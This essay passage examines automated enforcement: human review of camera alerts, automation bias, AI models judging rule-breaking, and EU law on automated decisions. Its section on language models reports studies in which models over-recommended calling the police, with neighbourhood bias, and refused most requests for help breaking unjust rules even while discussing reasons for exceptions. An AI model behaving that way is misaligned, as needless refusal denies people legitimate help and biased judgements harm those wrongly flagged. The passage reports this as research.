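A mistake in software affects everyone the software is applied to, while an officer who misunderstands a rule can wrong only the people he or she deals with. *The Automated Administrative State* describes American benefits systems that programmers had given incorrect rules, usually by accident. These systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. *The Automated State* (2024) points to failures in Michigan's unemployment system and in an Arkansas program that allocated home care, and to the Dutch child benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in January 2021.

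Shared errors are also easier to find and correct together, as when Moscow cancelled the fines for missing selfie requests sent at night. An agency has no comparable way to find everyone whom a tired officer treated unfairly. But this advantage helps little unless the agency looks for errors and is willing to admit them.

Another objection is that automation spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for a mistake. In Moscow, doctors, the app's developer and city officials all had a part in the fines, and in Westport the police relied on the manufacturer's claims about its drone. But legislators can assign responsibility by law. When French police flew drones unlawfully, the regulator sanctioned the interior ministry and held it responsible for what the drones could do, not only for how the police said they used them.

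### The case for deliberate inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues conclude from these objections that automated enforcement should be deliberately inefficient. Their argument has four steps.

1. Enforcing a law by hand costs time and money, so officers concentrate on the breaches that matter most.
2. Legislators wrote most laws on the assumption that enforcement would be limited in this way.
3. Automation makes each additional case almost free, which removes the limit.
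4. An authority that automates one stage of enforcement should therefore keep or add a comparable amount of human work at another stage.

For example, a person should review what cameras flag and hear appeals against automatic penalties. The paper also argues for preserving "indeterminacy", meaning that the outcome is not fixed in advance because someone can still consider the circumstances.

Legal limits can also create inefficiency. Police could easily listen to far more phone calls than they do, but they need authorisation for each wiretap. Iowa City drafted a stricter rule that banned automatic traffic surveillance and drones for enforcing certain traffic laws unless an officer was at the scene, saw the offence and personally issued the ticket. Such a rule keeps all of the officer's judgement but gives up most of the labour saving, and during an epidemic it would also bring back the risk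 of infection.

Hartzog and colleagues want to leave room for people to evade enforcement, for instance by wearing a mask to avoid facial recognition. They argue that societies sometimes change because people break unjust laws, and that perfect enforcement would prevent this. This is a better argument for protecting protesters from police drones than for letting people with COVID-19 leave home unnoticed.

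Revenue is an obstacle to the proposal, as the paper acknowledges. Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013, and a city with that income has little reason to slow its cameras down.

Who bears the inefficiency also matters. Moscow's fines cost the city almost nothing to issue, but patients had to spend a great deal of time contesting them. Hartzog and colleagues compare this kind of imbalance to a company's voicemail menu that keeps callers away from staff. According to Robohub, Harry Surden, who moderated the discussion at Stanford, suggested a useful test for software that removes videos over copyright. He thought appealing should be as easy as having a video taken down.

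### Whether discretion is worth keeping

The most serious objection to Hartzog and colleagues is that human discretion is often biased. They concede this and quote Elizabeth Joh, a legal scholar who has argued for replacing some of that discretion with automation. Joh notes that American police often use minor traffic offences as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes, and that repeated stops alienate whole communities. If cameras enforced traffic laws, officers would lose that pretext.

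Joh's argument is about the freedom to choose whom to stop, while the case for discretion is mostly about the freedom to let someone off. An authority can remove the first freedom and keep the second by having a camera check everyone and a person hear excuses. Hyderabad's street checks did nearly the opposite, because officers could choose whom to photograph.

Leniency can be biased as well. Suppose a camera correctly flags 1,000 people from each of two groups, and an official cancels 300 fines in one group and 100 in the other. The first group pays 700 fines and the second 900, although the camera treated them identically. But this gap is much easier to find than bias in street stops, because the camera has recorded everyone who could have been let off, whereas officers on the street keep no list of the people they ignored.

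### When human review corrects a machine

Nearly every proposal for safe automation includes human review, but the quality of that review varies widely. Hartzog and colleagues give a good example from Modesto, California, where police officer Steve Silva personally approved each red-light ticket. The camera company sent him about 40 cases a day, and he rejected about 20% of them. He checked that the light was red, the car had crossed the line and the driver matched the licensing records, and he said that any doubt counted in the driver's favour.

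Unlike many reviewers, Silva could see the original photographs, compare them with a separate record, and reject a case on his own authority. The work took him a few hours a day. He rejected 20% of the cases, which shows that he was not merely approving what the software sent, though it does not prove that the remaining 80% were correct.

In other cases people trust a computer too much, a tendency known as automation bias, and may do so even when they suspect it is malfunctioning. *The Automated Administrative State* gives this as a reason judicial review was of limited value to people whose benefits a computer had cut. Moscow's courts similarly showed little scepticism about the city's automatic fines in spring 2020.

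A recent American case shows that adding more people does not necessarily help. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle describes the arrest of Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee on 14 July 2025, after AI had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent 163 days in jail in two states before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Police, prosecutors and jail staff all handled her case, and each may have assumed that somebody else had checked the match. One serious check at the start would have helped more than several people passing the case along.

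The effect of a review can be calculated. In the earlier example of a crowd in which 2% of people wore no mask, software flagged 680 people, and only 190 of them were really unmasked. Suppose that a reviewer confirms all 190 and rejects a share c of the 490 false alerts. The share of confirmed alerts that are correct is then

190 / (190 + 490 × (1 − c))

A careful reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alerts raises the precision from 28% to about 79%. A reviewer who rejects only 20% raises it to about 33%, so two thirds of the resulting fines would still be wrong.

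Careful review takes time. If Silva spent three hours on 40 cases, he averaged four and a half minutes per case. At that rate, the 680 alerts would take 51 hours. Judging whether a face is covered is quicker than checking a red-light case, but an agency with thousands of alerts will still be tempted to rush its reviewers.

Review also fails when the reviewer has no evidence to check. In Moscow, for example, a missing selfie did not show whether the patient had gone out. An agency can test its reviewers by mixing in alerts it knows are false and counting how many they approve.

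### Language models as judges of rule-breaking

Mask detectors only had to classify a picture. Newer AI models can read a rule, look at a scene and write out a judgement, which might give software some of the flexibility that earlier systems lacked, but an early test was discouraging. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three models 928 videos from Amazon Ring home security cameras and asked separately whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had found a theft or break-in in 39.4% of the videos.

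| Model | Said a crime was happening | Advised calling the police | Advised it when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up about four fifths of its responses to the police question. In one example, GPT-4 said that a man waiting at a door was not committing a crime, but when asked whether to call the police, it recommended calling them because he might be stealing mail. Although calling the police without being sure of a crime can be sensible, Claude recommended it almost as often for videos without a crime as for those with one.

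Claude and GPT-4 also gave different kinds of answer for 77% of the videos, although each model nearly always repeated its answer when asked again. This weakens the argument from equal treatment, because even if a model is very consistent, the outcome can still depend on which supplier the agency chose.

Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police for videos from neighbourhoods with more white residents, after accounting for the type of activity and other factors. The models did not have the videos' locations, so they must have responded to something visible in the pictures. The researchers had expected bias by skin colour but found little sign of it in the recommendations to call the police, so an agency that tested only for that bias would have missed the difference between neighbourhoods.

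Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones can see in a video. Tests from 2026 have found subtler problems. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a scenario broke a particular rule, showing them either that rule alone or a full set of 57. The models found fewer violations in the same scenarios when they saw the full set, though either answer might be the right one. A hospital that uploads its whole rulebook to a monitoring system might therefore get fewer alerts than one that enters the rules one at a time.

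AI models often refuse to help someone break a rule even when there is a good reason to break it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 AI-generated requests for help with breaking a rule. In most, the rule was unjust, came from an illegitimate authority or had been unfairly applied, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. The models declined to help in 75.4% of these cases. They often discussed the reason for an exception and refused anyway. One model, Grok 4, was much more willing to help, but it also helped with a third of the requests to break good rules.

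Refusing to help someone break a rule differs from punishing them for breaking it, and the models refused some requests for other reasons, such as danger to the user. But they still refused about 60% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that a model will be lenient just because it can explain why leniency would be appropriate.

Models may be better than people at applying rules strictly. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model an appeal against a conviction that earlier researchers had given to real judges. About 10% of the judges reached a decision that contradicted their own reasoning, while the model never did. The model referred to precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, and never mentioned policy, which 16% of the judges did. Written explanations do not always reveal what caused a decision, but an enforcer that never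 considers a rule's purpose would have trouble with cases the rule's authors probably did not foresee, like the cigarettes in Tunis.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine has legal effects, and a robot that turned a patient away from a hospital might well have a similarly significant effect. A red circle on Amazon's warehouse screen has no legal effects.

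The article allows automated decisions, including fines, if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed to them, or if EU or national law authorises them. A law that authorises them must contain suitable safeguards for the people affected. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the safeguards must include the right to have a person intervene, to give one's side and to contest the decision.

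An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official approve a machine's decisions as a formality. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, flagging offenders with software is probably an automated decision if officials approve nearly everything it flags.

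When police and other authorities process data to detect or punish criminal offences, the 2016 directive that the Conseil d'État applied to the Paris drones covers them instead of the GDPR. The directive prohibits fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and gives people at least the right to human intervention.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems in certain high-risk uses, including some kinds of law enforcement, remote biometric identification and decisions about public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and the Act requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for these high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's ban on live facial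 recognition by police in public places, which has several exceptions, has applied since February 2025.

Even after 2027, the Act might not cover a system like Moscow's. Checking a selfie against a stored photograph only verifies that a person is who they claim to be, and the high-risk list excludes such verification. The rule that led to most of the trouble, a fine for any selfie that did not arrive within an hour, may be too simple to count as AI. The older data protection rules apply to simple programs too, and would have entitled a patient in an EU country to have a person review the fine.
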